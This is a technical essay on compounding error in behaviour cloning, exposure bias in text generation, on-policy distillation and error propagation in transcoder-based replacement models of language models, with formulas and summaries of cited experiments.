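They then construct tasks in which both the system on its own and the system under the expert's control are stable, and the expert is smooth and deterministic. Some learner can reach an error of order $\varepsilon_n$ on the expert's states. In use, however, every algorithm that returns a "simple" policy has an extra cost, on at least one of the tasks, of at least a constant times

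$$\min\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\;1/(ML^2)\}.$$

A simple policy depends only on the current state, has an average action that varies smoothly with that state, and adds either no randomness or the same randomness in every state. $L$ limits the slope of the average action and $M$ limits its curvature. For $T = 100$ steps, $1.05^T$ is about 130. The result applies to any method that learns from the recordings, including those that use rewards.

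The core of the construction is a pair of systems that the recordings cannot tell apart. With one of its parameters set to 0.4, the pair is as follows, where $x$ and $y$ are the two coordinates of the state and $u$ and $v$ are the learner's actions:

$$\text{System 1:}\quad x'=1.4x+0.6y+u,\qquad y'=-0.6x+0.2y+v$$

$$\text{System 2:}\quad x'=-0.9x+0.6y+u,\qquad y'=0.2y+v$$

If the learner does nothing, both systems return to zero. When $x=0$, both experts set $u=-0.6y$ and $v=0$. When $x$ isn't zero, the first expert adds $-1.4x$ to $u$ and the second adds $0.9x$. The recordings in this part of the task contain only states with $x=0$, so they don't show this difference.

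A smooth learner that copies the recordings plays approximately $u=-0.6y+kx$ near zero, for some number $k$. This multiplies $x$ at each step by $1.4+k$ in System 1 and by $-0.9+k$ in System 2. The multipliers differ by 2.3, so at least one has a size of 1.15 or more. In that system, a deviation of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 50 steps. System 1 was stable on its own because $y$ counteracted growth in $x$, but the copied action $-0.6y$ cancels that effect. The full construction adds a first step with a function that is hard to learn exactly, which supplies the initial deviation.

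When Simchowitz and colleagues trained a policy by ordinary behavior cloning on a task of this kind, it performed worse in closed-loop use even as its validation loss fell. Random actions did better than every learned policy they tried, because random actions didn't disrupt the system's own stability.

If the system can be unstable without the expert, the lower bound becomes a constant times $\min\{2^T\varepsilon_n,1\}$. This holds for every learner that has only the recordings, however complex its policy.

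### Escape routes

The stable construction fails if any of the three restrictions on simple policies is relaxed. In the example above, a policy with memory can identify the system from how $x$ responds to an action. A policy that alternates between the two experts' responses brings $x$ to zero within two steps. Choosing between them at random at each step also works in most runs, although a wrong choice multiplies $x$ by 2.3. A deterministic policy can get the same effect by switching abruptly between responses as $x$ changes size. Giving the learner the system's dynamics would also be enough, because it could then rule out every policy that makes the loop unstable.

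Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analysed two methods already common in robotics. The first is action chunking, which means carrying out several predicted actions without taking a new measurement. Suppose the system is stable on its own, and the policy is stable in the dynamics its predictions imply. Then long enough chunks keep the error in use to at most a constant times the error on the expert's states, for any $T$. The policy can't react to its own deviation during a chunk, so the system has time to shrink that deviation. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the stability constants. Predicting a long sequence but carrying out one action at a time doesn't provide this protection.

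For systems that are unstable on their own, one method is to add small random disturbances to the expert's actions in some of the recorded runs, while recording the actions the expert intended. The recordings then show how the expert recovers from nearby states. The disturbances spread furthest in the directions that the loop amplifies most, where the learner most needs examples. The theory requires smooth dynamics and an expert that stabilises the system, but it doesn't require querying the expert again after the data are collected. Some runs must stay undisturbed because the disturbances shift the expert's average path.

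### When the surrogate cannot equal its target

Many surrogates violate the first of Foster and colleagues' assumptions by design. A transcoder with few active features generally can't reproduce an MLP block exactly, and a small language model can't fully match a much larger one. Statisticians call this misspecification, which means that the set of available models doesn't contain the target.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measured its effect with the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions over whole texts,

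$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_x\left(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2,$$

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no overlap. If the best available model is at squared distance $\varepsilon^2$ from the target, training would ideally find one about as close. They prove that next-token prediction with log loss can instead return a model at a squared distance of order $\varepsilon^2T$, even with unlimited data.

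Suppose the best available model matches the target on all but a share $\varepsilon^2$ of texts, and on those it gives every token $1/W$ of the target's probability. These rare texts add about $\varepsilon^2T\log W$ to its average log loss. With $\varepsilon^2=0.0001$, $T=1{,}000$ and $W=100$, the penalty is 0.46. A model with moderate faults on every text can have a smaller penalty, and training then selects it even though its texts are much less like the target's.

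Changing the loss for each token can't remove this factor of $T$ in the worst case. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every method that fits a model one step at a time, including forward training, can incur it. But their example has a misspecification of only $2^{-T}$, so it doesn't establish the same penalty for a surrogate with substantial misspecification. A method that compares the probabilities of whole sequences under rival models avoids the factor, but it is impractical to compute. Rohatgi and colleagues also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can entirely avoid growth with $T$ for a simple class of language models.

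A developer who distils a large model into a small one, with access to the large model's probabilities, can mix a little of them into the small model's probabilities inside the logarithm. This prevents near-zero probabilities from dominating the loss and removes the dependence on $W$, but a factor of about $T$ remains.

Under misspecification, interaction with the expert can also help in a new way. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very complex and its second is simple. A learner with only recordings of the expert must copy the complex action, whereas a learner trained with DAgger can get that action wrong and learn to correct the result at the second step.

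### A test of action chunks on robots

Action chunks usually improve cloned robot policies, and a common explanation is that they limit compounding error. Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation against another, a form of misspecification. Most of these policies receive only the last one or two camera frames, while a human demonstrator also remembers what happened earlier. A policy that chooses again at every step can't tell how long a pause has lasted, so it may repeat the pause indefinitely. Carrying out a long chunk gets it past the pause.

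One experiment used two expert programs for a simulated task of screwing a leg into a table top. The first acted only on information in the last two frames, and the second also had hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements. Policies trained on 200 demonstrations from the first expert did best when they carried out one action at a time, while those trained on 200 from the second did best with chunks of actions of intermediate length.

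They then applied a variant of DAgger. For each expert and each of five chunk lengths from 1 to 15 actions, they collected 50 failed runs, and a person marked where each began to go wrong. The expert program took over from that point, and they added 40 successful corrections to the training data. They did this three times. If compounding error were the main reason to use long chunks, the corrections should have helped short chunks most. The best length shifted slightly towards shorter chunks for the first expert and not noticeably for the second. The corrections fixed missed insertions but not the endless realignment, because the second expert's corrections also depended on information the policy didn't have.

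Compounding error did matter with less data. With 100 demonstrations, even policies that copied the first expert did best with chunks of four actions. For handling hidden plans, more memory worked better than longer chunks. With 1,000 demonstrations from the second expert, policies that received 12 to 20 frames and used chunks shorter than four succeeded in 93.2% of runs, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy, which used chunks of six.

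Zhang and colleagues had found that chunks gave large gains on another simulated task, hanging a tool, where the policy received the full state and the expert had no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the small dataset or from the expert's success rate of about 70%. The success rate could matter because keeping only the expert's successful attempts can make the remaining actions depend on hidden history. Zeng and colleagues tested DAgger on one task for three rounds, so their results show that memory can matter more than compounding error, but not how often it does.

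### Which assumptions fit a surrogate

These bounds concern direct recursion, so they cover neither reward models nor monitors whose scores are only logged. Because tokens are discrete, a language model can match its target exactly, and the log-loss guarantee can apply if the model class contains that target. Activations and video frames are continuous, so a small squared error on recorded inputs guarantees little about closed-loop error unless the loop is stable. The multiplier can also vary with the state, as when a language model recovers from a bad sentence.

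A world model usually uses the same parameters at every step, but transcoders have separate weights for each layer, so their complexity term grows with depth. Their sparsity also adds misspecification. However, a stack of layers is short, so errors have few steps over which to accumulate. Over 17 layers, the recursion gives a final deviation of $8.3e$ for $a=0.9$, $17e$ for $a=1$ and $40.5e$ for $a=1.1$.

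The exponential lower bounds also apply to a learner that doesn't know the system's dynamics, and to the worst system in a family rather than a typical one. A researcher using a replacement model has the whole network, so they can estimate the multiplier by slightly changing the activations at one layer and measuring the change several layers later. The developers of a world model can do the same with a predicted frame, but this measures how the model responds to a disturbance, and the real environment may respond differently.

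## Exposure bias in text generation

A language model learns to predict each token from the preceding tokens of a real document. When it generates text, more and more of the preceding tokens are its own. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, point out that this is behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, so the bounds from imitation learning carry over. If the average error per token is $\varepsilon$, a text of $T$ tokens should have a total error between $T\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$. Researchers disagree about where in that range real models fall.

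### Separating exposure bias from ordinary error

Exposure bias is the extra error a model makes because the preceding words are its own instead of the true ones. A model can write badly without exposure bias. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) note in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* that a model that ignores all previous words has no exposure bias but writes nonsense.

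Comparing a model's raw loss on the two kinds of history would be misleading, because some histories are harder to continue than others. Almost any model can continue "Once upon a", and none can reliably continue "Her name is". Arora and colleagues therefore measure error against an oracle $o$, a stand-in for the source of true text, given the same history $h$:

$$\text{error}(h)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(o(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid h)\big).$$

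A perfect model $p$ has zero error on every history, however unpredictable the next word is. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be the average error per token on true histories of up to $l$ tokens, and let $R_l$ be the total error over $l$ tokens when the model supplies the history. The excess error is

$$\frac{R_l-l\,\varepsilon_l}{l\,\varepsilon_l}\times 100\%.$$

A toy example from He and colleagues shows how the two averages can differ. The language has only two words, A and B, and its four possible two-word texts are equally likely. The model starts 90% of its texts with A. Its error on the second word, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.4 after A and zero after B. Half of true texts start with A, so the model's average error on true histories is 0.2. On its own histories the average is 0.36, which is 1.8 times as much.

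Perplexity, the standard test score for language models, doesn't measure this difference. It is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token on true text, so a perplexity of 24 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely tokens. Because it is computed only on true histories, perplexity depends on $\varepsilon_l$ and not on $R_l$. Across text lengths, Arora and colleagues found that the logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error on true histories, but only 0.40 with the error per token on generated ones. Computing perplexity on the model's own text would not help either, because a model stuck in a loop gives each repeated phrase a high probability and would get an excellent score.

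### Measured accumulation and measured recovery

Arora and colleagues tested the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it continue up to a length of 512 tokens. Their oracle was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia. They repeated the test with different decoding methods, which are rules for picking tokens using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, and beam search looks for a likely sequence. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, and a temperature above 1 makes those probabilities more even.

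| Decoding method | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search | 70% | 0.81 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |

All four rows come from the same model, with the same perplexity. Human text scores 0.03 for repetition.

The excess grew almost in proportion to length, so the total error grew faster than linearly, as the theory predicts. But at 61% excess, the total was only 1.6 times the error of a model with no exposure bias, far below the worst case of about 500 times that the quadratic bound allows at this length. The oracle is another GPT-2 that was not trained on looping or incoherent text, so its probabilities are a doubtful standard for such text.

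He and colleagues tested for the same effect by training a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia text and having it continue either real passages or ones it had generated. These histories were 20 to 60 tokens long. They scored the continuations with BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with real text, and with similar metrics. Real histories improved the scores by about 1% at most, and the gap didn't widen with longer histories. Human raters scored quality from 0 to 5, giving an average of 3.61 after 60 real tokens and 3.59 after 60 generated ones. For consistency with the history, the averages were 3.93 and 3.80.

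A second test treated the 16-layer model as the source of all text, so the true next-token probabilities were known. A 4-layer model was trained on that text, and its next-token probabilities were compared directly with the larger model's. The smaller model's error was only 1% to 3% higher when it predicted from its own text than when it predicted from the larger model's. Shuffling the words of the preceding text raised the error by almost 90%, so the metric can detect a damaged history.

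They also let a model continue from shuffled text for a while before scoring it. The longer the model continued, the less the shuffling affected its score. This self-recovery corresponds to a multiplier below 1 in the recursion for growing errors. The result is limited, however, because BLEU and the other automatic scores measure whether text resembles Wikipedia, so a fluent continuation of a false statement would score well.

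The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. If the 39% excess for ordinary sampling at 512 tokens built up in proportion to length, it would be about 5% at 60 tokens, which is still more than He and colleagues found. The measures also differ. The distances in the swapping tests are bounded, but KL divergence has no upper limit, so a few tokens to which the model assigns almost no probability can dominate the average. The decoding method matters too. He and colleagues argue that training works against cases like their two-word model, because a model usually predicts best after words that were common in its training data, and those are also the words it should produce most often. That argument applies to sampling. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token even when its probability is only slightly higher than the next one's, so it can produce histories that are rare in both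 the training data and the model's own distribution.

### Is it a generalisation problem?

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argues that nobody had separated exposure bias from ordinary failure to generalise. Teacher forcing follows directly from writing a text's probability as a product of next-token probabilities. Minimising the cross-entropy is the same as minimising

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{data}}\,\|\,P_\theta),$$

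where $P_\theta$ is the model's distribution over whole texts, the one it samples from. A flexible enough model with unlimited data would therefore learn to generate correctly from true histories alone. In Schmidt's view, what people call exposure bias is a failure to generalise to new text by some standard other than likelihood, and the proposed cures work as regularisation, meaning changes to training that reduce overfitting.

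His experiment trained small recurrent networks on sentences from a million-sentence corpus of books. A plain language model had a loss of 47.65 per sentence on training data and 53.01 on test data. Replacing 1% of the true words in the histories with the model's own predictions raised the training loss to 48.08 and lowered the test loss to 52.90. Regularisation normally produces this pattern. The test loss is also computed with true histories, so the improvement can't come from better handling of generated ones. The experiment undermines likelihood gains as evidence of reduced exposure bias, but the differences are tiny and it doesn't measure exposure bias directly.

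### Newer models and their own mistakes

These experiments used models that are tiny by current standards. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) ran a similar swap on much larger ones. The prompt gives the model a dictionary that assigns an integer to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the user names one word, and the model adds that word's integer to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model updates the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so one early error doesn't automatically make every later turn count as wrong.

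Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns. To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers varied the share of wrong answers in the history while keeping its length fixed. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy dropped steadily as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models were less affected by the length of the history, but not by the errors in it.

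The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which write out intermediate reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to previous answers. Showing a non-thinking model only its most recent turns also helped, but this works only for tasks that don't need the older ones.

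Inserting errors shows how strongly a model reacts to a bad history, but not how bad its own histories usually are. To study those histories, Sinha and colleagues searched records of failed runs by AI agents and judged that repeating earlier mistakes contributed to about 20% to 48% of failures, depending on the benchmark. They did not test whether the runs would succeed if the mistakes were removed from their histories. The effect also depends on the task. For example, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models reliably kept a written counter that rose by one at each step.

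In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) repaired the histories in 111 wrong answers from three instruction-tuned models. They replaced the first false fact in each answer with the correct one and let the model write the rest again. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Replacing the false fact with a different false fact worked about as well, so the improvement didn't depend on the history being true and isn't strong evidence of exposure bias. When asked for the fact separately, the models got it right in only 2 of the 111 cases. The first error therefore came from missing knowledge, which is ordinary prediction error.

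A distilled model is a student that learns to imitate a larger teacher. Researchers can use the teacher itself as the oracle instead of an approximation, because the teacher is the target system and its probabilities are available for any history. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) uses these probabilities to measure the accumulated error of a student that processes images and text. The gap between the student's error on true histories and its error on histories it generated widened as the text grew longer.

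### Scheduled sampling

In 2015, Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling, which exposes a model to its own tokens during training:

1. Take a true text and go through it token by token.
2. Before each prediction, choose at random whether the previous token in the history is the true one, with probability $q$, or one the model has just generated.
3. Train the model to predict the next token of the true text in either case.
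4. Start with $q=1$ and lower it as training proceeds.

Ferenc Huszár objected in the same year that the true distribution doesn't minimise this objective. The trouble is in step 3, as a small example shows. Suppose half of all texts are "New York" and half are "Los Angeles", with each word a single token, and let $q=0.5$. When the history is "New", half of the time it is the true first word and the next word is "York". The other half of the time the model generated "New" itself, and the true text could be either one, so the training target is "York" or "Angeles" with equal probability. The prediction with the lowest loss is

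$$P(\text{York}\mid\text{New})=q\cdot 1+(1-q)\cdot\tfrac12=0.75 .$$

A model that minimises this loss writes "New Angeles" or "Los York" a quarter of the time, even with unlimited data. At $q=0$ it does so half of the time, because ignoring the previous word then minimises the loss. Teacher forcing does not cause this error.

Schmidt's results fit the objection. In a variant of his network that encodes each sentence as a short vector, the test loss was 52.66 without scheduled sampling. It fell slightly to 52.60 when scheduled sampling used the model's own words 1% of the time, and rose to 52.89 at 10%.

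DAgger avoids the problem because the expert responds to the state the learner is in. If the model generates "Los", an expert would continue with "Angeles". Scheduled sampling can only use the next word in the recorded text, which is correct for a different history.

### On-policy distillation

With a stronger model as the teacher, an expert is available for every history. On-policy distillation is DAgger's present-day descendant, and Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, describe a common version:

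1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes that response and computes the probability it would have given to each token, given the student's text up to that point.
3. Each token $y_t$ receives the score $A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_S(y_t\mid s_t)$, where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_S$ the student and $s_t$ the history.
4. An update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.
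5. The updated student writes the next batch.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is $\log 0.1=-2.3$. The teacher can score a whole response in one pass, so querying it takes far less effort than querying a human expert. Unlike DAgger, this version discards the earlier batches.

The usual alternative is off-policy distillation, which trains the student on responses generated by the teacher. Comparisons between the two often change the loss as well as the source of the responses. On-policy methods tend to use the reverse KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S\|\pi_T)$, which penalises the student for giving probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Off-policy methods tend to use the forward KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\|\pi_S)$, which penalises the student for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely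 under the teacher.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied the source of the training text and the loss independently. They distilled Llama models with 8 billion parameters into a student with 1 billion, on medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They ran each condition three times at each of two learning rates, with 150 training steps per run. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's own text and 73% with the teacher's. The loss mattered more. Across conditions, accuracy ranged from 71% to 73% with forward KL and from 35% to 72% with reverse KL.

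One benefit of training students on their own text was 10–15% higher accuracy, under both losses, when students trained on three-number puzzles attempted four-number ones. This advantage didn't reliably last after further training by reinforcement learning.

The teachers' responses in the main experiments averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, which gives errors little room to accumulate. On mathematics problems with responses of about 620 tokens, on-policy training with reverse KL performed best, but each condition was run only once. Larger students may also benefit more from training on their own text. *Data-Efficient Autoregressive-to-Diffusion Language Models via On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports consistent gains from doing so at 4 and 8 billion parameters, although its students are diffusion models, which fill in several tokens at once instead of writing strictly from left to right.

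A teacher's scores also depend on the history it receives. Piskorz and colleagues instructed a teacher to reason in Spanish, and in most conditions the students switched almost entirely to Spanish. Students trained with reverse KL on their own English text mostly continued in English, probably because the teacher still assigned high probability to English after English text.

This dependence can make the teacher a poor expert on a weak student's text. Zhao and colleagues compared standard on-policy distillation with a version in which the student writes all its responses once, before training starts. Both versions used the same prompts, loss and length limit. The fixed responses gave higher accuracy on competition mathematics in 14 of 17 student-teacher pairs, whose models had 1.5 to 235 billion parameters. The largest gain at the end of training was 13.1 percentage points, for a 14-billion-parameter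 Qwen3 student. The fixed responses also made training up to 11.4 times faster.

Fixed responses helped most when the student's likely tokens initially differed from the teacher's. In these pairs, the student's responses tended to grow longer during on-policy training and drift further from anything the teacher would generate, which made the teacher's scores on later tokens less useful. When the two models' likely tokens were already similar, fixed responses worked about as well as freshly generated ones or slightly worse.

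On the two teacher-student pairs where Zhao and colleagues tried fixed responses from the teacher, these worked less well than fixed responses from the student. The student also had to be competent at the start. When it was an untuned base model, whose first responses were poor, fresh responses worked better than fixed ones.

They also took students already trained on fixed responses and switched them to fresh ones. When student and teacher were poorly matched, accuracy moved towards the level that on-policy training reaches from scratch, even if the student had started above that level.

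## Replacement models: errors carried from layer to layer

Errors in a replacement model pass from layer to layer as it computes a single token, and also from token to token, as in any language model that is generating text. The horizon is the number of layers over which surrogates feed their outputs forward.

### Training on stored activations

Ameisen and colleagues ran the original network on text, saved its activations to disk and trained their cross-layer transcoders on them. The largest run for their 18-layer research model used about 3 billion tokens, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, used about 16 billion.

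Each feature has one encoder vector, which takes its input from the residual stream at the feature's own layer. It has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output at that layer and at every later one, so a feature in layer 3 of 17 has 15 decoder vectors. Training adjusts all layers together to minimise

$$L=\sum_{\ell}\big\|\hat{\mathbf y}^{\ell}-\mathbf y^{\ell}\big\|^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i\tanh\!\big(c\,\|\mathbf W^{\ell}_{dec,i}\|\,a^{\ell}_i\big).$$

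Here $a_i^\ell$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, $\mathbf W^{\ell}_{dec,i}$ is that feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants the researchers choose. The tanh function levels off at 1, so each strongly active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the second term, making that term roughly proportional to the number of active features.

In the replacement model, the transcoder's estimates overwrite the MLP outputs, so only the first transcoder layer receives the same input as in training. Every later one receives a vector that already contains earlier estimates. Write $\mathbf x$ for the original activations and $\tilde{\mathbf x}$ for those in the replacement model. The error in the transcoder's output at layer $\ell$ is then

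$$\hat{\mathbf y}^{\ell}(\tilde{\mathbf x})-\mathbf y^{\ell}=\big[\hat{\mathbf y}^{\ell}(\mathbf x)-\mathbf y^{\ell}\big]+\big[\hat{\mathbf y}^{\ell}(\tilde{\mathbf x})-\hat{\mathbf y}^{\ell}(\mathbf x)\big].$$

The first bracket is the error on clean inputs, which training minimises. The second is the change in the transcoder's output caused by its altered inputs, and no term in the loss measures it. Through attention, an error at one token position can also change the inputs at later positions.

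The cross-layer design bypasses part of this chain because features in layer 1, which have clean inputs, contribute directly to the estimate at layer 17. Per-layer transcoders each write only to their own layer, so with them the estimate at layer 17 depends entirely on an altered input.

### How often the replacement agrees

On clean inputs, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. It had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. Researchers usually calculate such errors from squared lengths. If these were calculated that way, the error vector was about a third as long as the true MLP output for the 18-layer model ($\sqrt{0.115}=0.34$) and almost half as long for Haiku.

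In closed-loop use, the best replacement model for the 18-layer network matched the original's most likely next token in 50% of test cases. Ameisen and colleagues took these cases from a varied public collection of text and kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to leave out "boring" ones. This filter removes easy tokens, on which even a damaged model would probably agree with the original. It also removes tokens that the original got wrong, and for many of those, no single token may have been clearly the most likely. The 50% therefore can't be converted into a rate of agreement on ordinary text.

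Agreement can depend heavily on the choice of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on prompts from the memory tasks under study. The model and transcoders also differed between the two results, so comparing the percentages doesn't show which method is better.

A match rate also doesn't measure how much of the damage comes from altered inputs. To measure that, a researcher has to run the same surrogates twice, once on the original network's activations at every layer and once on the altered ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) calls these tests clean-input and error-propagating evaluation.

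### Restoring exact agreement on one prompt

A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to why the original gave a particular answer. So Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. It has the same transcoder, with two additions:

1. It uses the attention patterns and normalisation denominators from the original model's run on that prompt. Attention patterns set how strongly each token position draws on the others. Normalisation denominators are the numbers by which the network rescales the residual stream before each block.
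2. At every layer and token position, it adds a stored error term $\mathbf e^\ell=\mathbf y^\ell-\hat{\mathbf y}^\ell(\mathbf x)$ to the transcoder's output.

Since $\hat{\mathbf y}^\ell+\mathbf e^\ell=\mathbf y^\ell$, each layer passes on exactly the vector that the original would have. The next layer therefore receives the same input as in the original model, so errors don't build up and the final output matches. Teacher forcing similarly keeps errors from building up across tokens by supplying the correct previous tokens.

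Freezing attention and normalisation makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The researchers can then split each feature's input into a sum of contributions and draw them as an attribution graph, with edges leading from the prompt's tokens through features to the predicted token. Each stored error becomes an error node, which influences later features but has no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show what caused the error.

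Error nodes can account for a large share of the influence on the output. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the original model completes with "telephone", 61% of the influence could be traced back through features to the prompt's tokens, and the other 39% started at error nodes. With per-layer transcoders, only 37% could be traced to the tokens, probably because a longer chain of features accumulates more errors.

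In another case, Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a scrambled request for malware that steals passwords, and Haiku refused. They couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal because almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes. The prompt was unlike the transcoder's training data. Attacks on a model often differ from that data too, so this is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the method to study attacks.

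### Same output, possibly a different mechanism

Adding the stored errors would make the replacement model match the original exactly on the input where they were recorded, even if the transcoder were untrained. Suppose the original computes $x^2$ and the surrogate computes $2x$. At $x=3$ the outputs are 9 and 6, so the stored error is 3 and the corrected surrogate gives 9. At $x=4$ the original gives 16, but the surrogate with the same stored error gives $8+3=11$.

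Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which fits a curve near one point and departs from it further away. But a first-order Taylor approximation matches both the curve's value and its slope at that point, while adding a stored error guarantees only the value. Here the curve's slope at $x=3$ is 6, and the surrogate's is 2. They call the missing property mechanistic faithfulness, the extent to which the original and replacement models respond alike when something inside them changes.

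Even a transcoder with no error on its training data could compute a different function on other inputs. The cross-layer design also encourages a shortcut in which a chain of features across several layers is collapsed into a single layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each of which activated the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in layer 1.

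The loss function favors one cross-layer feature over a chain of separate features. Suppose seven layers each need a decoder vector of length 1 for the same concept. Seven separate features with activation 1 have a combined penalty of $7\lambda\tanh(c)$. One cross-layer feature with all seven decoder vectors has a joint length of $\sqrt7\approx2.6$ and a penalty of $\lambda\tanh(2.6c)$, which is always lower. The single feature is easier for a person to follow, but the original network may strengthen the concept step by step. In that case, disrupting layer 4 would break the chain in the original network but leave the shortcut in the replacement model intact.

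### Perturbation tests

To measure mechanistic faithfulness, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both models and compared its effects on later layers. They altered the residual stream at one token position by adding a random vector, adding a feature's encoder vector or changing an earlier feature. They measured the effect at each later layer by subtracting the activations without the change from those with it.

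One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37°. Two vectors of equal length at that angle have a normalised squared error of $2-2\times0.8=0.4$. The figures are therefore consistent with an effect of roughly the right size in a somewhat wrong direction.

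The discrepancies compounded over further layers. The direction of the effect gradually became less accurate, and its size could become wildly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is part of the cause. If a disturbance doubles the length of the residual stream vector, the original network divides by a number twice as large before the next block, while the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old one. If they are right, some of the growth in error comes from how the graph is built rather than from the transcoder.

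Per-layer transcoders had a lower error one layer after the change, but in the largest sets their error grew slightly faster over several layers. This is weak support for the idea that cross-layer features help by shortening the chain. The test also understates one source of error, because the researchers froze the attention patterns in both models.

Predictions about individual features did better. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence predicted by the graph was 0.72. They warn that direct effects between two features are almost certain to match the predictions, because they follow from fixed weights. Indirect effects, where one feature acts on another through a third, are the informative part of the test. Ameisen and colleagues judge the predictions to be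 reasonably good a few layers downstream and much worse many layers downstream.

I would trust a short path in an attribution graph more than a long one, and neither without an intervention on the original model.

An intervention on the original model still depends on the surrogate, because the transcoder supplies the directions to change. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) takes a steering test from research on how language models plan rhymes and repeats it on open models. Steering raised the probability of the intended word to between 0.48 and 0.85 with some transcoders, but the probability never exceeded 0.000005 with others. The size of the effect varied with the transcoder, not the model, so a weak result may only mean that the transcoder is poor.

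### The same surrogates on clean and altered inputs

*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung et al., 2026) separates ordinary reconstruction error from error caused by altered inputs. It uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which reconstruct an activation vector from a small number of features. These SAEs replace the whole residual stream at the chosen layers, whereas a transcoder replaces only one block's contribution to it. The experiments used Pythia-1.4B, with SAEs at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18, and Gemma-2-9B, with SAEs at four to seven of its 42 layers.

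In teacher-forced replacement, every SAE receives the activation from an unmodified run. In sequential replacement, each SAE receives whatever the earlier replacements have produced.

The group also proposed a new kind of SAE. The residual stream carries old information forward, so SAEs trained separately at each layer encode much of it again. A residualised SAE, or ReSAE, encodes only what is new:

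1. Fit a linear map with an offset, $A\mathbf h+\mathbf c$, that predicts the activation $\mathbf h'$ at the next chosen layer from the activation $\mathbf h$ at the present one.
2. Train the next layer's SAE on the remainder, $\mathbf r=\mathbf h'-(A\mathbf h+\mathbf c)$.
3. In use, compute the prediction from the previous layer's reconstruction, and add the SAE's output to it.

This can keep the SAE's inputs familiar even after an earlier error. Suppose the previous reconstruction is off by $\boldsymbol\delta$, and the network's own layers turn that into an error of $A\boldsymbol\delta$ at the next chosen layer. The input to the next SAE is

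$$(\mathbf h'+A\boldsymbol\delta)-\big(A(\mathbf h+\boldsymbol\delta)+\mathbf c\big)=\mathbf r,$$

exactly as in training. The error stays in the reconstruction, because step 3 adds $A\boldsymbol\delta$ back, but it no longer pushes the SAE into unfamiliar territory. The cancellation is only as good as the assumption behind it. $A$ describes how activations at two layers vary together across ordinary text, and the network may transmit an artificial error differently.

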